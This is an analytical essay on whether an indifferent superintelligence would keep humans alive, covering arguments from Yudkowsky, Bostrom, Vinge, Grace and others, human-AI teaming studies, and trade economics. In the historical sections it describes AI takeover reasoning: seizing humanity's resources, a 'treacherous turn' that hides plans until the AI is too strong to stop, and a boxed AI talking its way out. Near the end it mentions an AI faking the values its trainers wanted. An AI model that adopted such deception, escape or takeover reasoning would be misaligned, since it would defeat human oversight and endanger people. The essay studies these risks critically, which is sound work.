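# Would a Superintelligence Have Any Use for Humans, and What Can Lists of Threats Tell Us About It?

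## The argument and where it came from

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have disputed since the 1990s whether a machine far more capable than people would have any reason to keep them alive. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that it would have none. On this view, the machine could get whatever people provide more efficiently from something else, it could put the land and energy that sustain them to other uses, and people would lack the power to stop it. Nobody can describe in detail how such a machine would defeat humanity, but supporters of this view think that should reassure no one, because the machine would be better than people at finding ways to do it.

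The argument has four premises:

1. For almost any goal, a superintelligence has better substitutes for humans.
2. Keeping humans alive uses resources that the superintelligence could use otherwise.
3. People could not stop it.
4. Failing to think of a way in which it could win is weak evidence that there is none.

A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and invention. A *better substitute* is something nonhuman that does a human's job for the AI using fewer resources overall.

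Premises 1 and 2 concern value: what people are worth to the AI and what they cost it. Premise 3 concerns power, and premise 4 concerns evidence. A rough inequality shows how they fit together. Write *b* for whatever people add to the AI's goals that no substitute could add more cheaply. Write *c* for the most that the AI could gain by using their land, energy and materials in some other way, and *r* for the cost of removing them, including the risk that the attempt fails. ("Removing" covers taking what people live on as well as killing them outright.) An AI that pursues only its own goals removes people when

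$$c > b + r.$$

Premise 1 puts *b* near zero and premise 2 makes *c* greater than zero. Premise 3 makes failure unlikely, which removes what might otherwise be the largest part of *r*. The conclusion needs all three. Useless people would survive if they were very hard to remove, or if they were almost no burden to the AI and removing them would be a slightly greater burden.

Premise 4 blocks one way of arguing that *r* is large, but it supplies no term of the inequality. Suppose someone draws up a *threat list*, a set of risks or attack routes (ways an AI could defeat or kill people) that people have thought of. A critic then finds a flaw in every entry and concludes that people are safe. According to premise 4, that conclusion does not follow, or follows only weakly. But the premise does not supply a working route either, so a reader can accept it in full and still be undecided about whether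 people would lose.

Definitions of superintelligence vary in ways that affect the argument. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book brought the subject to a wide readership, meant minds that far outdo today's best human thinkers across a wide range of general mental abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a stricter definition. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* reserves "artificial superintelligence" for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including military ones. This makes premise 3 almost true by definition, and the main dispute becomes whether anyone will build such an AI. Under Bostrom's definition, premise 3 still needs an argument, because an AI could outthink every individual scientist and general and still have to contend with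 billions of people who already hold the factories and the weapons.

### The assumption of indifference

All four premises apply to an *indifferent AI*, one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, for or against. If an AI valued people even a little for their own sake, the inequality would need another term in favor of keeping them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, treat indifference as a separate claim. *Its Favorite Things*, their online supplement to a chapter of their 2025 book, makes two central points: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The premises above include only the point about efficiency.

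The usual support for indifference is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, even a very clever machine would not have to be kind, but this leaves open which goals developers will in fact produce. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, accept the thesis but point out that people will create their own successors, and so may be able to influence those successors' goals. They call this task challenging but perhaps possible.

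Critics can accept the orthogonality thesis without conceding much. In 2016 Yudkowsky sent the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered list of statements and asked which ones he denied. The first was orthogonality, and the next was that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI gives up the best alternative use of the same resources. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

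The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, drew the distinction most sharply. It is one thing to say that if a superintelligence forms the goal of sending humanity extinct, people could probably do little about it. It is another to say that progress in AI is likely to yield a superintelligence with that goal. Agar thought that Bostrom's thought experiments supported the conditional claim and gave no support to the prediction, and that only the prediction could justify delaying research. The same holds for the four premises. They describe what would follow from an indifferent superintelligence, and they do not show that anyone will build one. (Agar wrote of an AI that aims at extinction. The argument here needs less, since an indifferent AI could bring extinction about on the way to something else.)

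Agar's reasons for optimism have held up less well than the distinction. Agar was optimistic because AI systems were clumsy agents. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could give "Christchurch" as an answer but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the ability to plan and act to arrive in small steps, and thought this would protect people. AI systems have since closed much of that gap. As of December 2026, the strongest ones work as agents, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that had been open for decades. They remain uneven at paid professional work, where much of their output falls short of a human professional's, and they are not superintelligent in the sense defined above. Agency did come in steps, as Agar expected, but no one can tell from that alone whether friendly goals come with it.

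A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The four premises address only the second question, so someone who thinks alignment is easy can accept all four without being worried.

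### From Vinge to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry that machines might take over is much older than the argument about usefulness. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the field with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

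Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, disputed that proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He replied that such a machine would not be people's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge was denying that people could use the machine, though later readers often group his remark with the claim that a superintelligence would have no use for people. His comparison doesn't support that claim, since humans do use rabbits.

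Later in the paper, Vinge came closer to premise 1. He supposed that a world after superintelligence would still have plenty of niches for minds of roughly human ability, for instance as components in the lower functions of larger minds. None of these minds would have to be biological humans. This is already the idea of a better substitute, because demand for human-level work could continue without any demand for humans. Vinge also borrowed a dark joke about nanotechnology from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had said that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens.

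The same paper contains earlier versions of the premises about power and evidence. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, "helpful advice" to those masters would surely lead to release. Vinge called this kind of mind, human-like but faster, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and no amount of extra speed would give a dog human insight. Vinge also reported that science-fiction writers who seriously tried to extrapolate now felt "an opaque wall across the future". These passages are weak arguments, because the prisoner story assumes that the captors go on taking advice, and a writer's failure to imagine the future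 doesn't show how powerful any machine would be. Vinge concluded from them only that physical extinction was "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest.

The point about resources came up on a mailing list before the end of the decade. Billy Brown had written that a superintelligence would hardly care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not. He argued that if it were better off with these atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead, unless people had made sure that it was ethical. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that moving matter in bulk would seem agonisingly slow to a mind running 10<sup>12</sup> times faster than a human one. Such a mind would convert a few cubic metres into a computer and then probably leave, either for a custom-engineered reality or for a place with more exotic physics, such as the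 surface of a neutron star.

In terms of the inequality, Brown argued that *c* is tiny, and Bostrom replied that even a tiny *c* is enough. Bostrom's reply works only if the effort of removing people is even smaller than *c*. Brown's argument also has a gap, because an AI that found the work tedious could leave machines behind to do it. Later versions have not much improved on how this exchange framed the disagreement about premise 2.

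The best-known wording of the point comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Read literally, this is a weak reason for killing anyone, since human bodies make up a minute share of the matter on Earth. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who quote a version of the line, give a stronger reading, in which the AI takes the resources that people depend on. They argue that almost any final goal, even one that sounds as harmless as solving the Riemann hypothesis (a problem about prime numbers), would give a superintelligence reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and improve itself. Writers on AI call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. People might be no better placed to negotiate with such a machine than chimpanzees are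 to negotiate with humans.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the AI a second motive: people would threaten its plans because they would object to losing their resources. Bostrom's book of the same year, *Superintelligence*, states both motives in one sentence, which Agar quotes: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". But the less power people have to interfere, the less reason an AI has to remove them as a threat. If nobody could hinder it at all, only the resource motive would remain. The second motive therefore applies mainly while people could still do damage, say by building a rival.

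For that period, Bostrom (2014) describes a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. An AI without a decisive strategic advantage may hide its plans until it is too strong for anyone to stop. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the book's reasoning. Its premises are that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control, including humans, that its intelligence would not determine its goals, and that superintelligences with different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". Agar reads that phrase as human extinction, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk, as quoted by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), also covers the permanent and drastic destruction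 of the potential of intelligent life. By that definition, an AI that kept a few people in an enclosure forever would have caused an existential catastrophe, even though humans would not be extinct.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the whole argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the thesis as the claim that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than their title suggests. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life. They still think it overwhelmingly likely that the AI would consume the Earth for resources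 and wipe out humanity in the process. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

That is much more confident than Vinge's "one possibility", and the premises about value cannot explain much of the change, since Bostrom was already arguing from the usefulness of atoms in 1999. The added confidence must come mainly from judgments about how likely developers are to end up with an indifferent AI and how little people could do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue the second point in a chapter called "We'd Lose", and the online supplement of the same name adds reasons to think that trying to counter, contain or keep up with such machines is risky. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) concedes that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, but denies that this is a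 reason for optimism. The book's website compares the situation to a game against a strong chess program, which will predictably win even though its moves are hard to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use chess as evidence about whether humans would be useful to an AI. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams into tournaments, hoping they would play better than either could alone. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* reports that teams of humans and AIs now play better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same result almost everywhere, and conclude that for an AI to bother keeping humanity around, people would have to be "the best way for it to achieve some preference". That condition is too strict, because by the inequality above, people who weren't the best way to achieve anything could still survive if the AI would lose more than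 it gained by removing them.

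## What it means for a superintelligence to have no use for humans

The phrase "no use for humans" can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI often slide between them:

1. Humans are *useless*. Nothing they could do, and nothing an AI could make out of them, would advance its goals at all.
2. Humans are a *net burden*. They could contribute something, but less than they cost.
3. Humans are *replaceable*. They could contribute, perhaps more than they cost, but a better substitute exists.
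4. Humans are *dispensable*. The AI could manage without them.

Suppose a job is worth 10 units to the AI, counted in whatever it is trying to get more of. A human would use up 4 units doing the job, and a machine would do it equally well using 1. The human is neither useless nor a burden, since hiring one would leave the AI 6 units ahead. But the machine would leave it 9 ahead, and the job only needs doing once, so the AI has no reason to hire the human. If the human used up 12 units instead of 4, the AI would turn them down even if no machine were available. Dispensability is the weakest of the four claims, because the AI could manage without humans and still benefit from having them, as a household can with a dishwasher.

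On the strongest reading, a superintelligence "unable to use humans for any purpose" is one for which humans are useless. A single exception refutes this, and Yudkowsky's line about atoms supplies one, because an AI that can use a person's atoms has a use for that person. The inequality in the previous section requires much less, since *b* is zero if humans are merely replaceable. In the example, *b* is 0 even though the job is worth 10.

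### The better-substitute argument

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly defend replaceability. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that humans are "useful for many things" but argue that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. They also write, in the same passage, that "almost no problems benefit from including humans in the mix", and that people who helped with a power plant or an experiment would just slow the AI down. This second claim is stronger, because a replaceable worker still helps when no replacement is available, but a worker who slows everyone down is worse than having no worker at all.

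The claim is limited to humans who are "happy, healthy, free." An AI might still have some use for humans who are none of these things, so finding a use for humans would not show that they have a future they would want.

The argument that a superintelligence would have no use for humans requires its substitutes for them to be cheaper as well as better. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that some tasks have little headroom, meaning room for improvement above human level. No machine can win at tic-tac-toe more often than the best humans do, and forks are already about as good as forks can be. On such tasks, extra intelligence doesn't help, so a machine would be the better choice only if it cost less. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have plenty of headroom, but doesn't find this obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares expect artificial minds to have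 the advantage on cost too, because they think such minds would need much less energy than people.

### Thinking alongside an AI

Researchers have tested humans' usefulness for thinking far more than any other proposed use. Besides chess, Yudkowsky and Soares cite medicine, and report that doctors who diagnose with an AI's help often do worse than the AI alone.

In "centaur" chess, a human and one or more computers play as a team. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually contributed little chess judgment. The human's job was to decide which program to trust when several disagreed, and as engines grew stronger that job stopped being worth doing. The choice mattered again once engines built on quite different principles appeared, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, but this time a program made it.

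It is less settled whether humans still add anything in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult computers. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively argues that they do, because a human can tell the computer which opening lines to analyze deeply. A news summary on Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship were draws. That many draws would be likely if the engines chose nearly all the moves, but also if both players contributed something and good defense was still enough to draw. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with an engine playing unaided.

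Medical evidence shows how a human can make a good system worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong mammogram readings that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent, and experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Agarwal and colleagues found that people also discount AI advice when it is right. A better AI can also make its users careless. In a study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

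*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To average results from different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than humans working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

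That average conceals a split. When the human was better alone, the team beat both partners, finishing 0.46 ahead of the human. When the AI was better alone, the team finished 0.54 behind it. One group of researchers in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks, always with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
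| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule an AI, and that people who are bad at it cannot. If they are right, humans have poor prospects as partners of a superintelligence, because it would be better than them at nearly everything.

Those experiments mostly predate the current generation of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, that gap shrinks to 0.20. The margins of error around the old and new gaps overlap, so the figures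 don't show that human partners are getting worse.

The way the researchers produced the second review is also a small piece of evidence. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the human authors designed the process and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

The experiments are good evidence that humans make poor supervisors of systems that outperform them, but much weaker evidence that human input would be worthless to a system that made the final decision itself. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which lets a weaker judge overrule a stronger one. A superintelligence would have no reason to copy that arrangement. It could ask for a human's opinion and ignore it, so bad advice would at worst waste the time taken to collect it. The 2024 review also left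 out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where one might expect a partner to matter most.

### Why a poor teammate may still be worth employing

A person who lowers a team's accuracy at one task may still be worth employing at another. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI reads scans more accurately alone than with a radiologist checking the results. The hospital should take the radiologist off the scans, but if it is short of people to perform biopsies or explain results to patients, the same radiologist is still worth employing. The hospital's test measured only what the radiologist adds to scan reading.

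Some of the evidence on human-AI teams fits this. In the 2026 review, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. An MIT Sloan article on the 2024 results likewise reports that teams work when the human and the AI each do what they do best. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, expects AI to take over any task whose output is easy to check, perhaps within a few years. But "that is not most tasks", he adds in MIT CSAIL's *Why You Can't Just Swap Humans for AI*.

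All this describes present systems in organizations that people run. A superintelligence would employ humans elsewhere only if some work remained that it would rather not spend its own capacity on, and the economics of trade bears on whether any would. Human workers would also lose some of their current advantages if humans no longer did the hiring. One such advantage, as Grace notes, is that people have reason to prefer human workers where trust matters, because nobody can yet verify an AI's values.

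Grace also argues that the fair comparison is between an advanced AI and a human with the best available tools. Counting the tools would narrow the gap in ability but would not show the human to be much more useful. If the AI already owns the tools, the human adds only what the two can achieve together beyond what the tools can achieve alone.

### Advice, specimens, company and bargaining

For advice in general, a superintelligence would probably do better with other AIs than with humans. A group can benefit from a weaker member who makes different mistakes, which is a reason to keep human advisers. But Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than humans do. Chess gives this some support, since engines with different designs now supply the variety and a program picks between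 them. Current language models give less support. Vaccaro and colleagues, who had one company's model audit the work of another company's models, caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. That seems to be a limitation of how developers build AI today, and an agent that understood minds well enough to design them could presumably make them differ on purpose. The exception would be advice about what humans are like, which an AI would need only while humans mattered to its plans.

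Other writers have hoped that an AI would keep people as objects of study. The machine-learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building AIs with the overriding goal of finding simple explanations for whatever they observe. He reasoned that such an AI should find humans fascinating because they produce science and art, which both reward a taste for simplicity. Yudkowsky answered Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, and *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page on the book's website, repeats the reply. The AI could build devices that generate complicated data from a simple starting number and then reveal the number. Each device would give it a complicated observation with a simple explanation, and it could get these thousands or millions of times more often per second than by talking to people.

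The substitute is plainly better for Schmidhuber's goal, but it would not help an AI that wanted to understand the world as it is, including how intelligent life arises. Humans would be a rare specimen for such an AI, since they are the only technological species anyone has observed. The usual substitute for living humans in this case is a record of them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its history might preserve human brains, or store a file of how people's atoms were arranged. A record takes fewer resources to keep than a living population, but it contains only what someone thought to measure, while living people can answer new questions. A very complete record might close that gap by letting the AI run copies of people. Even if it did not, a few thousand humans would probably serve the AI's purpose as well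 as eight billion.

An AI may not care about its origins. In *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that archaeology is almost unique to contemporary Western civilization. Other civilizations read the texts their ancestors left but rarely excavated their remains systematically. This is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that even intelligent beings who care about their history may not study it thoroughly.

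A more cautious version of the argument is that an AI should keep humans in case it later discovers a use for them. James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues make this case in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter to a future AI. They reason that an AI that expects to turn whole planets into computers should also expect to learn a great deal, perhaps including a reason to want people. Kanad Chakrabarti updated the letter in *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), hoping it would end up in AI training data. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) offers around 40 arguments in a similar spirit. One is that the atoms in human bodies are worth so little to an AI that even a slight chance of humans proving useful is worth more.

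Turchin's comparison addresses the claim that humans are a net burden, but it weighs their usefulness only against the value of their atoms. The land and energy that people live on are worth far more. The comparison also doesn't address whether humans could be replaced. A stored record might preserve most of the same chance of being useful while using fewer resources. A commenter on the 2023 letter, writing in the role of the AI, pointed out another weakness. The AI would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure of the best strategy, but it would eventually work that out, so its uncertainty would protect them only temporarily.

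A superintelligence that wanted company could get it more easily from something other than humans. The artist George Widener makes complex pictures out of digits that he believes only a future AI will be able to decode. He hopes to persuade it that humans are entertaining. But an AI with a general taste for interesting company could design companions to suit that taste, and the best possible design probably would not be a human. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have this taste at all. Chess programs win without anything like a human player's drive to win, and a superintelligence might similarly learn about the world without feeling fascinated by it.

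A superintelligence would find humans hardest to replace when bargaining with other powerful agents. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that spares humans and respects their property shows other AIs, or aliens, that it is safe to deal with. An AI could perhaps kill a person and later make a perfect copy, but it would still not have spared the original. Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens might be able to tell survivors from recreated humans, perhaps because the aliens had picked up Earth's radio signals or had been watching all along. They also suggest that the AI might be inside a simulation built to test how it treats people.

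These arguments depend on observers who may not exist and, if they do, may not care. The same commenter asked why other unfriendly AIs would think less of an AI for killing humans, and pointed out that AIs might merge their goals instead of trading. There may also be equally remote reasons to kill people, which would cancel the reasons to spare them. Turchin replies that the two sides are not symmetrical, because only an AI that spares people can change its mind later. This reply works only if waiting is safe. Turchin thinks the AI could make the risk as small as it liked, but waiting might be dangerous for the AI while people can still build a rival.

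Even a successful argument of this kind might save very few people. A rejoinder with the same main title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, but with reasons not to preserve humanity, accepts that some of the letter's arguments are valid grounds for keeping some humans, but denies that they require keeping anywhere near the present number. One reader also worried that the letter might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving them good lives.

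### Goals that refer to humans

In all the cases so far, the AI wants something that people happen to provide. If its goal refers to people directly, the better-substitute argument no longer applies, because a substitute for a person is not a person. This is the main exception to the argument, and its defenders accept it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that horses have lost most of their economic usefulness but are still around because some humans like having them. An AI that liked having humans around more than it liked anything it could build out of them would not kill them.

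Such a goal need not involve kindness. An AI's goal might be to have as many humans as possible press a button marked "approve". If it gave no weight to their welfare, it would be indifferent in the sense used here, but it would still need humans. They would survive, perhaps in miserable conditions, unless the AI came to count as human something that took fewer resources.

For people to flourish, the AI would have to care about them in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are many ways to care a little about people, and expect very few of them to turn out well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they illustrate this with an AI that has picked up, among billions of other preferences, a faint one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might decide that nearly all living things count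 as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms.

Their case rests on the claim that far more possible outcomes lack a flourishing humanity than include one. But a count of possibilities is a poor guide to probability, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train systems on huge amounts of human writing and reward them for being helpful to people. Grace notes that a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever do. If AIs learn human values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining errors may be small. Grace allows that an AI might only pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good behavior in training is little evidence of what an AI would do once it was much smarter and had many more options. The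 size of the exception therefore depends on how training shapes goals, not on whether humans are useful.

### Stock's contrary view

The biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that an AI with no affection for people would still find them very useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, he points out that people already devote their working lives to mining rare earths and building the power supplies, chip factories and data centers that AI runs on, and that they believe all of this is their own idea. He also calls them "pretty cheap". They might also be worth keeping as insurance against a crisis the AI had not foreseen.

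Stock's examples show that present AI systems still depend on human labor, but they don't show that people would remain the best available workers, and Stock does not expect them to. Stock supposes that within about a century people could have built intelligent robots and trained them to do everything humans now do, after which an AI that had tired of people could easily get rid of them. Stock doubts that it would bother, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space to a wet planet, and because human needs are small compared with the energy available to any advanced civilization.

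## Trade with humans and the cost of keeping them alive

A producer that is better at making everything can still gain from trading with a worse one. David Ricardo showed this for countries in the early nineteenth century. In his example, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, while Portugal, which makes both goods with less labor, needs only 170. Both countries end up with more if they trade and each concentrates on the good in which it has a *comparative advantage*, meaning the good it can make by giving up less of the other good than its trading partner would.

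If the same logic covered a superintelligence, people would not have to be good at anything to be worth dealing with. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the idea with invented numbers:

| Energy needed to make one | Hamburger | Cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Making a video means giving up one hamburger for the human but four for the AI, which could have made four hamburgers with the same 20 joules. So the human should make the videos, even though the human uses 500 times as much energy on each one. If they swap one video for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would gain from trading a video for any amount between one and four hamburgers.

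### Adding upkeep

The trade saves the AI 10 joules. But the human spent 10,000 joules making the video, and the AI could have made 500 videos with that energy. An AI in this position would prefer trading with people to not trading, but it would much rather have their energy supply.

The post probably overstates how reckless this would make the AI. It assumes the human can make a hundred videos a day, and concludes that the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That follows only if the AI could fail and keep trading almost as before. If a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would be risking 10 joules per video to win 10,000, so it would try only if its chance of success were better than one in a thousand. It would accept a lower chance as it became more efficient, because each trade would then save it less energy.

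The 10,000 joules represent a person's *upkeep*, the energy, land and materials needed to keep someone alive and working. (Real upkeep is higher, since people also need food when they aren't working.) Leaving aside the effort of removing people, keeping a human is worthwhile for the AI only if the human's output is worth more to it than the best other use of those resources. In the example, a video is worth at most 20 joules to the AI, because it could make another for that much, so the human would have to live on less than 20 joules per video.

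When people and the AI draw on the same pool of energy, and the AI can take over people's share, comparative advantage no longer matters. All that matters is which of them can produce more with each joule.

The answer can change if the AI also runs short of something that people do not use, such as computer chips. Suppose a task would take the AI *e* joules and *k* units of computing power, and a human who did it instead would cost *u* joules to keep. Write *p* for the number of joules that the AI would give up to get one more unit of computing power. The human is worth keeping when

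$$e + pk > u.$$

If a video takes the AI 20 joules and one unit of computing power, the AI should keep the human once that unit is worth more than 9,980 joules to it. Economists who think human work could survive are mostly arguing that the value of a unit, *p*, might stay high.

### What Ricardo took for granted

Ricardo's result assumes that each side has a fixed number of workers, that bargaining takes few resources, and that each side's property is secure, including from the other side. These assumptions hold roughly for trading nations.

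The assumption about workers fails most clearly. Portugal could not turn English pasture into more Portuguese workers, but an AI with enough chips and power can run another copy of itself. The resources that keep a human alive could therefore support more AI workers instead.

Secure property matters most for people's safety. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another LessWrong post, points out that a country in Ricardo's model can always refuse to trade and live on what it makes itself, so no offer can leave it worse off than it would be alone. If England conquered Portugal, the English dictator would still want to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese could fare well or terribly depending on what the dictator wanted. They might die if they refused the work. The two countries could still specialize, but there would no longer be a guarantee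 that both benefited.

The economist Henry Thompson argues that even an AI that could take everything might choose not to. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he imagines an AI that wants zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. Nobody can punish it, and people have nowhere to flee. If it takes all their zinc in the first year, it gets a large haul *S*. People then have little reason to go on mining, so it gets only a small amount *s* in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets a middling amount *T* every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's zinc compared with this year's. It will prefer to tax when

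$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

With *S* at 100, *T* at 40 and *s* at 10, for instance, the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. In this account, the worst outcome requires an AI that is impatient, cannot be punished and has no rivals to which people could escape.

The weak point is *s*. In Thompson's model, an AI that ruins the miners gets only the little zinc they still produce, and nothing that its own machines could dig out of the same mines. If those machines could dig 50 units a year, seizure would bring 100 units at once and 50 a year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from taxes. A more patient AI would find seizure even more attractive. Thompson thinks people would still be the AI's miners because of comparative advantage, since the AI would have better uses for its processing power, such as designing nanomachines.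 So the argument again depends on whether *p* is high.

The same goes for Thompson's bleakest case, in which the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI paid them in advance. But this threatens the AI only if it has no cheaper way to get the zinc.

### Why people don't trade with ants

A common objection to the hope that a superintelligence would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. This implies that ants have nothing to offer, which Grace (2023) thinks is wrong. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if the food were sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire the colony, and that it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean in return. Ants would have an even bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers.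 They could also agree to leave people's houses in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden.

Grace argues that people don't make these deals with ants because they can't tell the ants what the job is or that there is a reward. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face the same communication problem.

Grace's argument shows that a vast difference in power doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless, but it does less to show that people would be useful. Ants would be worth hiring because humans are too big to crawl through pipes and have no cheap machines that can do it. Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while AI systems will probably eventually do everything humans do. She adds that AI may become very powerful before then.

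Even if people had no skills an AI could use, they could save it some trouble by moving out of its way, and it could ask them to. This would help people only if there were somewhere to go that the AI didn't want. Bargaining would also take a little of a fast-thinking AI's time because people reply slowly, although it could leave a small part of itself to wait.

### Horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply once motor vehicles arrived. Yudkowsky uses them to show that Ricardo's law doesn't account for whether feeding a horse enough to keep it alive is profitable. The economist Noah Smith gives a fuller account in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). The main problem was that horses needed stables on urban land and people's time to look after them, and both became more valuable in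 other uses. Food mattered less because calories were getting cheaper.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects to using horses as a counterexample to Ricardo's theory of trade, because horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theory never applied to them. The objection is fair, but it should not reassure people. Unlike horses, people own themselves and their land, but a superintelligence that could take both would remove that difference.

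Defenders of human work also point out that people, unlike horses, can learn to use new machines such as trucks and become more productive. People also own the machines today and spend some of the profits on one another's services. These are good reasons to expect human work to outlast many kinds of automation, but they weaken if the machines no longer need operators and fail if the AI keeps the profits.

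### If computing power stays scarce

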